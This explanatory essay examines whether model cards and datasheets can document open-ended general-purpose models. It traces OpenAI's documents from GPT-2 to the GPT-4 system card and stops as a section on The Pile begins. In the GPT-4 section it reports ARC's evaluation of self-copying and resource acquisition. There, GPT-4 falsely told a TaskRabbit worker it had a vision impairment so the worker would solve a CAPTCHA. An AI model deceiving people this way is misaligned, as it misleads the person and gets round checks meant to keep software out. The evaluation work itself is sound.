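# Whether model cards and datasheets can document open-ended general-purpose models

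## What model cards and datasheets record, and what they assume

A model card is a short structured document that gives a trained machine-learning model's intended use, test results and known limits. A datasheet answers a set of questions about a dataset, including why and how people made it, what it contains and what others should use it for. Both formats date from 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) first appeared as a draft in March 2018 and in final form in 2021. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the card as a complement to the datasheet and was presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. By late 2025 each paper had more than 2,000 citations, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models,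 had adopted the card.

The proposals came after a run of failures that developers had not reported and perhaps had not noticed. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru then tested three commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph. The programs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. An average accuracy figure hides a gap like that, and buyers in 2018 rarely got even the average. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such errors came to light only after companies had deployed the models and the people affected had complained.

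### The datasheet

Gebru and colleagues took the idea for datasheets from electronics, where every component comes with one that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In a January 2020 draft, they use capacitors as the example. Real capacitors depart from the textbook ideal in different ways, and a departure that is harmless in one circuit may ruin another, so an engineer needs the datasheet for the particular part. Biases in a dataset can likewise spread through any system built on it. The comparison fits the format of a datasheet better than the testing behind it. Component makers test against international standards, which the International Electrotechnical Commission develops with the help of nearly 20,000 experts. Machine learning had no such standards in 2018, and a dataset has no short list of physical quantities to measure.

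The questions fall into seven groups, which follow the life of a dataset. The motivation questions cover who created the dataset, why, and who funded it. The composition questions cover what each item represents, how many there are, whether they are a representative sample of a larger set, and what errors or confidential material they include. If the data relate to people, the creators also state which subpopulations appear and whether a reader could identify individuals. The collection questions cover how the creators obtained the data, what they paid the workers, and whether the people concerned knew and consented. The questions on preprocessing, cleaning and labelling cover what the creators did to the raw data and whether they kept a copy of the original. The questions on uses cover what others have done with the dataset, what else it could be used for, and what nobody should use it for.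 Distribution covers licences, fees and export controls, and maintenance covers who corrects errors and what happens to old versions.

Gebru and colleagues do not want software to fill in the answers, since a large part of the purpose of a datasheet is to make creators think before they collect data. They also tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped under one heading, so the final version spreads them across the other groups. Answering late, or on someone else's behalf, leaves gaps. When Gebru and colleagues wrote a sample datasheet for a well-known text dataset from 2004, they had to mark the answers to several questions as unknown.

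### The model card

Mitchell and colleagues envisage a card of one or two pages with nine sections:

1. Model details: the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and a contact address.
2. Intended use: the main uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. Warning labels on food and toys inspired this last item.
3. Factors: whatever may change performance, including groups of people, instruments (the camera, for instance) and surroundings (such as lighting).
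4. Metrics: the performance measures, the reasons for choosing them, any decision thresholds, and the uncertainty in the figures.
5. Evaluation data: the test datasets, and why and how the developer prepared them.
6. Training data: the same detail if possible, and otherwise at least how the groups are distributed in the data.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results for each factor alone and for factors in combination.
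8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms, and what the developer did about them.
9. Caveats and recommendations: anything left over, such as groups missing from the test data.

The seventh section, the most important, calls for disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. Mitchell and colleagues use a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why evaluations should also cover combinations of groups. The judges saw no discrimination against Black women because the company hired women as secretaries and Black people as factory workers. But all the secretaries were white, and all the Black factory workers were men. Checking sex and race separately missed the exclusion of Black women from both jobs.

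### A worked card: the smile detector

The first of the two sample cards in the paper describes a neural network that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling. Its intended uses are drawing cartoon smiles on pictures, describing photographs to blind people, and finding the smiling shots in an album. The card rules out emotion detection because the people who labelled the training photographs judged how the face looked, not what the person felt. Both the training and test photographs come from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures. The card splits its results by age (young or old) and gender (male or female), which annotators also judged by appearance.

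Like many classifiers, the network produces a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the score at which "smiling" begins. The card uses 0.5. A higher threshold would produce fewer false smiles and more missed ones, which is why the card has to state it. At 0.5, each group's results fall into four counts. Take an invented group of 200 photographs, half of them of smiling people:

| | Actually smiling | Actually not smiling |
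|---|---|---|
| Model answers "smiling" | 88 true positives | 8 false positives |
| Model answers "not smiling" | 12 false negatives | 92 true negatives |

The card reports four error rates based on such counts. Its own wording of two of them is confusing, so the definitions here follow Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*:

- False positive rate: false positives as a share of everyone who is actually not smiling. 8 / (8 + 92) = 8%.
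- False negative rate: false negatives as a share of everyone who is actually smiling. 12 / (88 + 12) = 12%.
- False discovery rate: false positives as a share of all "smiling" answers. 8 / (88 + 8) = 8.3%.
- False omission rate: false negatives as a share of all "not smiling" answers. 12 / (12 + 92) = 11.5%.

The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. The other two rates measure how often the model's answers are wrong, so they also depend on how common smiling is. Suppose that only 25 people in a second group of 200 smile, and that the model keeps its 8% false positive rate and 12% false negative rate. It finds 22 of the 25 smiles and wrongly labels 14 other faces as smiling. The false discovery rate rises to 14 / 36, or 39%, although the model's error rates on smiling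 and unsmiling faces are unchanged.

The card's main finding is that older men have a much higher false discovery rate than the other groups, meaning that the model is wrong unusually often when it marks an older man as smiling. The model may misread older men's faces, or few older men in the test photographs may be smiling, and a reader also needs the false positive rate to tell which. Men as a whole also have a higher false negative rate, so the model misses more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the detector may be a poor choice for a diverse audience and that further training on pictures of older men might help.

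A model can look fair or unfair depending on which error rates its developer reports. Verma and Rubin trained a simple classifier on 1,000 German loan applications and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. The false discovery rates were nearly equal, at 27% for men and 26% for women. But the false positive rates were 70% and 55%, so men with bad credit were much more likely than women with bad credit to get a good rating. A model card listing only the false discovery rates would have made the classifier look fair. Mitchell and colleagues therefore advise developers to list the false positive, false negative, false discovery and false omission rates, and to explain which they prioritize.

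### Why each version needs its own card

The second sample card covers the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The classifier scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. According to the card, the classifier is meant to support human moderators and give feedback to people writing comments, and should not be used for fully automated moderation or to judge particular individuals.

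Early models of this kind gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the fault to the training data, some 128,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall, and the model had learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. Adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, reduced the problem without making the model worse overall. Dixon and colleagues measured the bias with 77,000 test examples, which they made by putting identity terms into template sentences, half of them toxic.

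The toxicity card uses a version of that test and reports a measure called pinned AUC for each term. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Pinned AUC uses a mix of comments, half containing the term and half drawn from the whole test set. A model that scores everything containing "gay" too high then gets a low figure for "gay". Mitchell and colleagues print the results for versions 1 and 5. Version 1 does badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 is far more even across terms. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for version 1 and for version 6, which came slightly after version 5. Pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.96 for "gay", from 0.85 to 0.98 for "homosexual" and from 0.91 to 0.99 for "lesbian".

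Someone running a gay community forum had good reason to avoid version 1 of the toxicity classifier but could at least consider version 5. A single card for both versions would have misled that person about one of them, so Mitchell and colleagues ask for a new card with every release.

Pinned AUC turned out to be sensitive to the mix of test examples. When Borkan and colleagues deleted half of the harmless test sentences containing "gay", version 1's score for the term rose from 0.87 to 0.91, even though the model had not changed. The measure is reliable only if every group has the same balance of toxic and harmless examples, which is true of the template sentences but rarely of real comments.

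### Four assumptions

Model cards and datasheets both rest on assumptions about what they describe. Neither paper lists these assumptions, but four of them matter for what came later.

One assumption is that the developer can list the model's uses. Nearly everything else in a card depends on this list, because Mitchell and colleagues tell developers to choose the groups, metrics and test data to suit the intended use. Yet even a narrow classifier can be used in ways its card doesn't list. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective API. In 61 of them, researchers used it to evaluate large language models, mostly by grading what the models wrote, and in 29 they used it to filter text for training such models. Perspective API's model card mentions neither use. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge the same limit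 for datasets, writing that dataset creators "cannot anticipate every possible use".

A model card also depends on someone being able to list the conditions that affect performance. The smile card lists age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant, but reports results only for age and gender, the only ones CelebA has labels for. Readers can at least see that gap, whereas a condition nobody has thought of is harder to deal with. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the Jigsaw team found that its toxicity model did well on the test data, then audited the human labels as an extra precaution, but users still discovered a problem with identity terms. The toxicity card reports on identity terms because people had already run into that failure.

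The third assumption is that there is a right answer to score against. All four error rates count disagreements with a label, so they are only as good as the label. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) asked two people to label 1,000 CelebA photographs independently. The two people disagreed about "smiling" on 141 photographs and about "young" on 169. The error rates on the smile card run from about 4% to 14%, so the two people disagreed about smiling about as often as the model disagreed with the labels in its worst results. Toxicity is even less clearly defined. Jigsaw's definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that under its instructions to raters either condition is enough. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing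 systems other than classifiers across groups, such as translation or speech recognition, but these too have reference texts to mark them against.

Finally, the model or dataset has to stay the same for as long as people rely on its documentation. Jigsaw retrained its toxicity model without publishing a log of changes or letting users stay on an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version of the service. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the order of a published ranking of 37 language models changed. Nobody will be able to repeat the check after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. For datasets that are updated occasionally, Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet with each update, but they admit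 that their questions may not fit data that change constantly.

Mitchell and colleagues write that their framework "can be used to document any trained machine learning model". This is fair as a claim about the card's headings, because developers may adapt the sections and every model has a maker, a date and some test results. But the paper's examples are all narrow, so they don't show whether a completed card would tell users what to expect from a general-purpose model. The section on intended use covers whether the developer had "general or specific tasks in mind", but its example is plant recognition, either worldwide or in the Pacific Northwest.

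The paper acknowledges that developers may be unable to describe their training data, for instance because the data are proprietary, and its toxicity card gives only an outline. It also acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that standards could soon become strict enough to prevent misleading cards, so they recommend outside audits and adversarial testing alongside model cards. These caveats concern whether developers can and will disclose what they know, while the four assumptions concern whether they know it.

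### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, which researchers also call a foundation model, is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks, including tasks its developer did not plan. The European Union's AI Act has a similar legal definition. As quoted by the European Commission, it says such a model shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products. Large language models, which generate text in response to a written prompt, are the most familiar example. Developers and researchers have used both formats to document these models and their training data, including a model card for OpenAI's GPT-3 and datasheets for collections of web text.

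Such a model puts all four assumptions in doubt, though some more than others. The most doubtful is that a developer can list the model's uses, because openness to unplanned uses is part of the definition. Without that list, a developer has no obvious basis for choosing groups, metrics or test data. The list of conditions also grows, because the wording of a prompt, the language, the length of a conversation and the tools connected to the model may all change the result, and differently for each task. Some tasks, such as arithmetic and many programming problems, still have a right answer, but there is no single correct summary, business letter or piece of advice. Stability depends on how the developer releases the model. A downloaded copy stays the same until its new owner trains it further, after which the original card no longer describes it. A developer that runs the model as an online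 service can change it at any time, as Jigsaw did with a far simpler model.

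## OpenAI's documents from GPT-2 to GPT-4: from intended uses to listed risks

OpenAI published its first model card for a general-purpose model in August 2019, seven months after Mitchell and colleagues presented the format. The card described GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in web text. OpenAI later published cards for GPT-3 and several related models. For GPT-4, in March 2023, it wrote a "system card" of about 60 pages that dealt mostly with risks. These models are all obsolete now, but their documents still matter because they show one developer trying to fit general-purpose models into a format made for classifiers, then dropping most of that format.

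### GPT-2: researchers, and a few guesses

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, holding back the larger ones at first because it worried about misuse. When it released the largest in November, OpenAI said it had published the model card to give people "a sense of the issues inherent to language models". Mitchell and colleagues had wanted a more practical document that helps people decide whether a model suits their purpose.

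OpenAI's *GPT-2 model card* (2019) lists AI researchers and practitioners as the model's intended users, and research into how large language models behave as its main use. It also lists secondary uses that OpenAI thought likely: help with writing, fiction and poetry, and entertainment such as games and chatbots. It rules out any use that requires the text to be true, because models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction". That exclusion is hard to reconcile with help in writing ordinary prose, since most of that prose is supposed to be true.

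OpenAI also advised against building GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the deployer, the person or firm putting the model to a particular use, first studied the biases relevant to that use. Under the 2019 template, the developer does this study and publishes the results. OpenAI had a good reason to leave the study to deployers, since different biases matter in a fantasy game than in a tool for writing job advertisements, and only the deployer knows which product it is building. But anyone could download GPT-2, and nothing obliged deployers to do the study or publish the results.

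The card reports only one finding about groups of people, that tests for gender, racial and religious bias showed no significant difference between the two largest versions, with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). This result only compares the two models, so both could be badly biased. OpenAI took it as a reason for similar caution with every size of GPT-2. It covered all four sizes with a single card, although Mitchell and colleagues had asked for a new card with each release.

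OpenAI was more open about the training data, though it never released the dataset. In *Add model card*, a contributor named Marissa later submitted a fuller card for the largest GPT-2, written by the Hugging Face team. It describes the data as about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up, excluding Wikipedia, and points to OpenAI's list of the 1,000 most common websites. The team also added ten test results from OpenAI's research paper, including one test on which GPT-2 correctly guessed the last word of 63% of passages. The card does not break down any of the ten results by group, and it lists the carbon emissions from training as "Unknown". Outsiders could improve the documentation only with facts that OpenAI had published and tests that someone had run.

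In the caveats section of its own card, OpenAI wrote that because GPT-2 had learned from text across the internet, it was "difficult to know what disciplined testing procedures can be applied to it" to understand its abilities fully. The company asked researchers to investigate and share their results. OpenAI also used this section to discuss misuse, because the 2019 template has no heading for it. The section covers attempts to detect machine-written text, including OpenAI's own detector, which was about 95% accurate. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had already shown that misuse was practical by fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further on selected text) to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

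### GPT-3: permission instead of a list

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. It could often perform a new task from an instruction or a few examples in the prompt, without further training. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and, from June 2020, gave developers access through an API, which let their software send prompts and receive text.

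The GPT-3 card dates from September 2020. It is short, and it departs from the template most in its treatment of use:

| Field | 2019 template | GPT-2 card | GPT-3 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users and uses | The main users and uses the developer had in mind | Researchers and practitioners; some likely secondary uses | Developers with API access, for a wide range of functions; also researchers |
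| Out of scope | Uses to avoid | Uses that need true text; systems that interact with people, until the deployer studies bias | No list; OpenAI's approval process and usage guidelines decide |
| Results by group | Error rates for each group and combination of groups | None; a comparison of bias tests on two model sizes | None; a general warning about stereotypes |
| Training data | Full detail, or at least how groups are distributed | Web pages linked from Reddit; the most common websites | Filtered web text, pages linked from Reddit, two collections of books, English Wikipedia; a warning that richer, younger, male and American views dominate |

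OpenAI reviewed each customer's plans before granting access to GPT-3 and again before the product launched, under guidelines that resemble what developers now call an acceptable use policy. Customers had to describe their uses, so OpenAI no longer had to predict them. It could also refuse a customer or cut one off, which it could not do with people who had downloaded GPT-2. But the model card no longer told readers which uses were suitable, and OpenAI did not publish the reviews that contained this information.

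A review could also miss what users could do with a product. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) describes AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on a fine-tuned GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any subject, so a product that seemed to have one purpose gave them access to GPT-3's whole range. After almost two years of running the API, OpenAI reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

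OpenAI tested GPT-3 for gender bias by giving it sentences about 388 occupations. For 83% of them, GPT-3 was more likely to continue with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. Dario Amodei, then a research leader at the company, described its studies of racial, gender and religious bias as a first step. The occupation result shows a tendency in the text GPT-3 writes, but an employer couldn't use it to estimate how often the model would misjudge a woman's job application, which is the sort of figure that disaggregated evaluation is meant to supply. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a discussion in which one participant observed that bias is especially hard to address in a system like GPT-3 because people usually analyse bias for a particular use.

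The documentation also lagged behind the product. OpenAI last changed its public GPT-3 files on September 18, 2020, according to the *GPT-3* page on Ecosyste.ms, which lists software projects. In January 2022 the company wrote a card for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and again named API developers as the intended direct users. But the card covers the models described in a research paper. OpenAI said the versions customers used were made with a slightly different procedure, which it promised to explain in a later publication.

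DeepMind, a British laboratory owned by Google's parent company, avoided some of these difficulties by not releasing its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. The model card in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) lists DeepMind's own researchers as the intended users and research on language models as the main use. DeepMind could be fairly sure of that list because nobody else had the model. The card was as general as OpenAI's about other people's uses, ruling out harmful or deceitful uses and any use in products without further work on safety and fairness.

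### A card for one task

In the same month as the GPT-3 card, OpenAI published a much more specific one, *Model Card* (2020), for a model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short English summaries. OpenAI first trained the model on the same data as GPT-3, then fine-tuned it on summaries from Reddit, and finally used about 70,000 human comparisons to train it to produce summaries that people preferred.

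The main use is summarizing posts from one Reddit dataset and articles from one collection of news stories, "as this is where we have evaluated its performance". OpenAI therefore says that users should not apply the model to other kinds of text until somebody has tested it on them. Summarizing text in other languages is out of scope because OpenAI fine-tuned the model only on English. OpenAI also advises against fully automated summarizing where mistakes would be serious, and says the model will probably be worse at dialogue or translation than existing models of the same size, such as GPT-2.

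The card also includes a usable measure of failure. Contractors gave 7% of the summaries a score of 4 or less out of 7 for accuracy, and OpenAI warns that the share would probably rise on unfamiliar kinds of text. Someone thinking of using the model could compare that 7% with the error rate they could tolerate. The two models had the same early training, but the GPT-3 card has no comparable measure because GPT-3's task was not narrowed in this way.

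Having a fixed task did not make the summarization model's card complete. OpenAI warned that summaries might be biased against certain groups but had not measured how much. With a fixed task, known source texts and paid raters, it could have compared the accuracy of summaries of posts by or about different groups. The missing group results for GPT-3 therefore have two possible explanations. Such results are hard to define for a general-purpose model, but OpenAI also omitted them for the summarization model, where they were feasible.

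### The problem of unknown uses

The card for the smile detector needed only 16 numbers to report four error rates for each of four combinations of age and gender. If a developer reported the same kind of results for a general-purpose language model across 50 tasks, 20 languages, 10 groups of people and 4 measures, the card would need 50 × 20 × 10 × 4 = 40,000 numbers.

Estimating each error rate also takes many graded answers. For a rate of about 10%, measuring it to within three percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level takes about 384 (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03²). The 10,000 combinations of task, language and group would then require about 3.84 million. One person grading an answer a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 32 years to grade them all.

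A developer with enough money and patience could produce all 40,000 numbers, since software can grade arithmetic and multiple-choice questions cheaply. It could publish them as a searchable table, so nobody would have to read them in order. The harder problem is that the numbers cover only the 50 tasks on the list. However long the list is, a customer whose task isn't on it learns little from the numbers unless the task closely resembles one that the developer tested.

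Testing only a model's most common uses, as a developer might reasonably propose, would serve most users and would have improved the GPT-3 card a good deal, but it could miss rare uses that carry much of the risk. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* contrasts recognizing simple patterns in text with running a suicide hotline, which is far harder to do safely. A hotline might account for a tiny fraction of a model's traffic but a large share of the harm the model could do.

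The GPT-2 card's advice that deployers should test for their own use is limited but sound, because a deployer can name the task, the users and the consequences of a mistake. In effect, this narrows the general-purpose model to something a 2019 card can describe. But deployers may not have the money and access to test properly, and they still depend on the developer for facts about training.

### The problem of unknown capabilities

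A developer could in principle learn every use of its model by watching its customers, but it still might not know what the model can do. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic attribute this to the fact that the overall quality of large models is predictable, while their particular abilities often are not.

The predictable part is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For each word, the model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, and the loss is larger when the word that actually comes next had a low probability. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters in the right proportions. The curve is a power law:

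loss = k × C^(−a)

Here C is computing power, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. If a is 0.05, ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 11%. Developers can therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model before they train it, which makes the investment less risky.

But nobody buys a language model for its loss. Customers want it to add, translate or write programs, and Ganguli and colleagues give three examples of such abilities improving abruptly:

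- Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%.
- Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on a broad test of knowledge and understanding, where guessing earns 25%. The full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.
- A series of Google models barely improved at writing programs while their size grew a hundredfold. Then a doubling, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, raised the share of correct programs from 6% to 13%.

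Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and performance on a single task to the weather on one day. Any one task is a tiny part of the text that the loss covers, so performance on it can change quickly while the loss changes smoothly.

In the paper's own experiment, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime, a task they think no language model should perform. Courts in parts of the United States have used a program called COMPAS to make this prediction. The researchers took records of more than 7,000 defendants in Florida, wrote a short description of each, and gave the descriptions to models of different sizes. Although nobody had designed it for this task, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS.

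The experiment also produced the figures that a 2019 model card calls for. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending 1.92 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race. In absolute terms, the language model made fewer such errors than COMPAS for both groups. Ganguli and colleagues warn that the records contain many errors and biases. Still, disaggregated evaluation works on a general-purpose model once somebody has picked a task. The developer had no reason to choose this task until a team went looking for an example of a hidden and harmful ability.

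Unknown uses and unknown capabilities call for different remedies. A developer can learn about uses by asking customers, reviewing applications or studying how people use the service. These methods would not reveal an ability that no customer has tried. Testers have to search for such abilities, and they can report only on what they searched for. Ganguli and colleagues welcome model cards and datasheets as steps towards common standards, but they expect that developers and users may be unaware of most of what a trained model can do.

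### The dispute over emergence

Researchers call an ability emergent if it appears in a larger or later model and they did not predict it from earlier ones. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples from several families of models. On each task, the smaller models did about as well as guessing, but scores rose sharply beyond a certain model size. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

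Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the sharp rise often comes from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives an answer full marks if every part is right and nothing otherwise. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets a four-digit answer entirely right with probability p⁴. Applied to GPT-3's addition scores, on the simplifying assumption that every answer has four digits, this gives:

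| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Whole answers right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | Under 1% | Under 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The scores in the column of whole answers appear to leap from nothing, while those in the column of digits climb far more steadily. A researcher who had tracked the digit scores might have predicted the improvement. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the right one, the jump largely disappeared. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence involved either exact matching or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option ranks first. Schaeffer and colleagues also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-recognition models by choosing a harsh enough measure.

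Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact matching could hide gradual progress on long answers. They thought this explanation was incomplete because performance also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, which had one-word answers. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that all-or-nothing scoring affects multiple choice as well. When they measured the probability the model gave to the right option, the multiple-choice curves also became smoother.

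The reply explains many published graphs, but it is less useful to someone writing a model card, because the harsh measure is often the one that matters. An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, and a program with one wrong character may not run. If a model goes from getting 1% of sums right to 80%, the accountant sees a sudden change, even if the accuracy of each digit rose gradually.

If Wei and colleagues are right, results from smaller models are a poor guide to a larger one, so a card must rest on tests of the finished model, repeated with every increase in size. Schaeffer and colleagues' account would let a developer track finer measures during development and include forecasts in the card, along with the measures used. GPT-4 gives some support to both views. According to its technical report, OpenAI accurately forecast the model's success on a set of programming problems, using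 models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The report also described a reasoning task on which performance had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Both sides of the dispute plotted scores on tasks that someone had already chosen. A smooth curve for predicting reoffending would have helped only a developer who had thought to plot it, so the dispute does not solve the problem of abilities that nobody thought to test.

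### The GPT-4 system card

The term "system card" came from Meta, which used it in February 2022 for a document on how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Several models together produce the ranking, so a card for any one of them would not explain what the user sees. OpenAI borrowed the idea for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's system cards were longer documents that covered a model together with its safeguards and product setting, and they focused mainly on risks and tests for them. The major developers' system cards of 2025 and 2026 take the same approach.

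OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* covers 12 areas of risk but does not list intended uses. The risks include false statements, harmful content, bias, privacy, cybersecurity, weapons, effects on jobs, and people relying on the model too much. OpenAI chose areas where earlier models had caused trouble, where experts saw possible dangers, or where users were showing more interest. It described the document as "not comprehensive".

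Much of the evidence comes from comparing two versions of GPT-4. The early version followed instructions but had few safeguards, while the launch version was trained further to be helpful and harmless. When asked how to launder money or to write a threatening letter, the early version complied and the launch version refused. When asked for a program that rates attractiveness by race and gender, the launch version warned that the idea was subjective but still wrote the program. The comparison shows what the safeguards changed, which the GPT-2 and GPT-3 cards could not show. But OpenAI states that it picked the examples to illustrate particular concerns, so they do not show how often either version misbehaved. OpenAI's tests of false statements come closer to measuring this. The launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements in general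 questions, and 29 points higher when it had to stick to a supplied text.

OpenAI also brought in more than 50 outside experts to attack the model and look for flaws, a practice called red teaming. Their findings are too detailed for a one-page card. In tests on weapons proliferation, GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research compared with a search engine, but its answers were often vague, impractical or wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts had advanced education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that how it recruited them favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. The choice of experts partly determines which abilities they find.

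The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and hand work to copies of itself. In one task, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. It messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Overall, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources.

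OpenAI stated the limits of that finding. ARC could not fine-tune the model, and it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. Both limits concern elicitation, the use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. When elicitation is weak, a model may fail at a task it is capable of, so only a success is conclusive. OpenAI wrote that no one could reliably judge the launch version until ARC had fine-tuned and tested it, but the company released GPT-4 without waiting for those tests.

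The system card also leaves out fine-tuning by customers and GPT-4's ability to interpret images. Excluding images made some sense, since most users could not yet upload any, and OpenAI published a separate system card when that changed in September 2023. Excluding fine-tuning is harder to justify, because OpenAI ends the card by advising developers to plan for sudden jumps in ability after release, and names fine-tuning and prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning as possible causes.

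### Risks in place of uses

Organizing the document around risks let OpenAI document a model without knowing its every use. A list of serious harms is shorter than a list of possible tasks, and one test can be relevant to many products. For example, whether a model can write convincing fraudulent emails matters for both law firms and game companies that use it. The new format also let OpenAI describe monitoring, usage rules and other safeguards outside the model. It gave experts a defined role, whereas the GPT-2 card had only invited researchers to investigate and share their findings.

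The GPT-4 system card gave deployers less information about ordinary uses. A school choosing a tutor or a company sorting customer complaints would learn from it that GPT-4 makes things up and can reproduce stereotypes, but not how well it does their task or for whom it does worse. OpenAI noted that performance was lower for speakers of some languages and that any use in allocating jobs, loans or other opportunities would need careful testing across groups. Its own work on bias concentrated on offensive or stereotyped portrayals. As in 2019, OpenAI left deployers to study their particular uses, and it recommended that developers building on GPT-4 give their users detailed documentation of what their systems can and cannot do.

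A list of risks is also open-ended. OpenAI based its 12 areas partly on experience, and it had already seen GPT-3 misused in ways it had not expected. Listing risks still helps testers set priorities, because if they are bound to miss something, they do better to start with the worst potential harms.

The sharpest criticism in March 2023 was about information that OpenAI had but withheld. The technical report accompanying the system card gave no details of GPT-4's size, architecture, computing power, training method or dataset, citing competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason, that safety would matter more as models grew stronger, and that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake. In the same article, Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI objected that people need to know what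 went into a model to judge where it will fail.

Schmidt's point is strongest on training data. The system card explains how OpenAI filtered out some erotic text, because the filter addressed a listed risk. In May 2024 researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models checked OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-4 item by item. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* credits the company for describing that filter but gives it a zero on disclosing the copyright status of the data. OpenAI's argument about competition explains the missing information well enough, but it has nothing to do with how open-ended the model's uses are or how hard its abilities are to find. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 cards described training data even though those models were just as hard to test for every use.

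## The Pile, C4 and BookCorpus: datasheets for web-scale training data

OpenAI refused to describe GPT-4's training data, but even developers who are willing to describe theirs have usually not read it. The datasheet questions suit a collection whose makers have looked through it, but the text used to train a general-purpose model comes mostly from software that copies web pages by the million. C4, a well-known collection of this kind, holds about 156 billion words and punctuation marks. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need roughly 5,000 years to finish it.

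Researchers have still documented some of these collections in detail. The Pile's creators answered the datasheet questions themselves, while outsiders investigated BookCorpus and C4 after others had trained well-known models on them.

### The Pile

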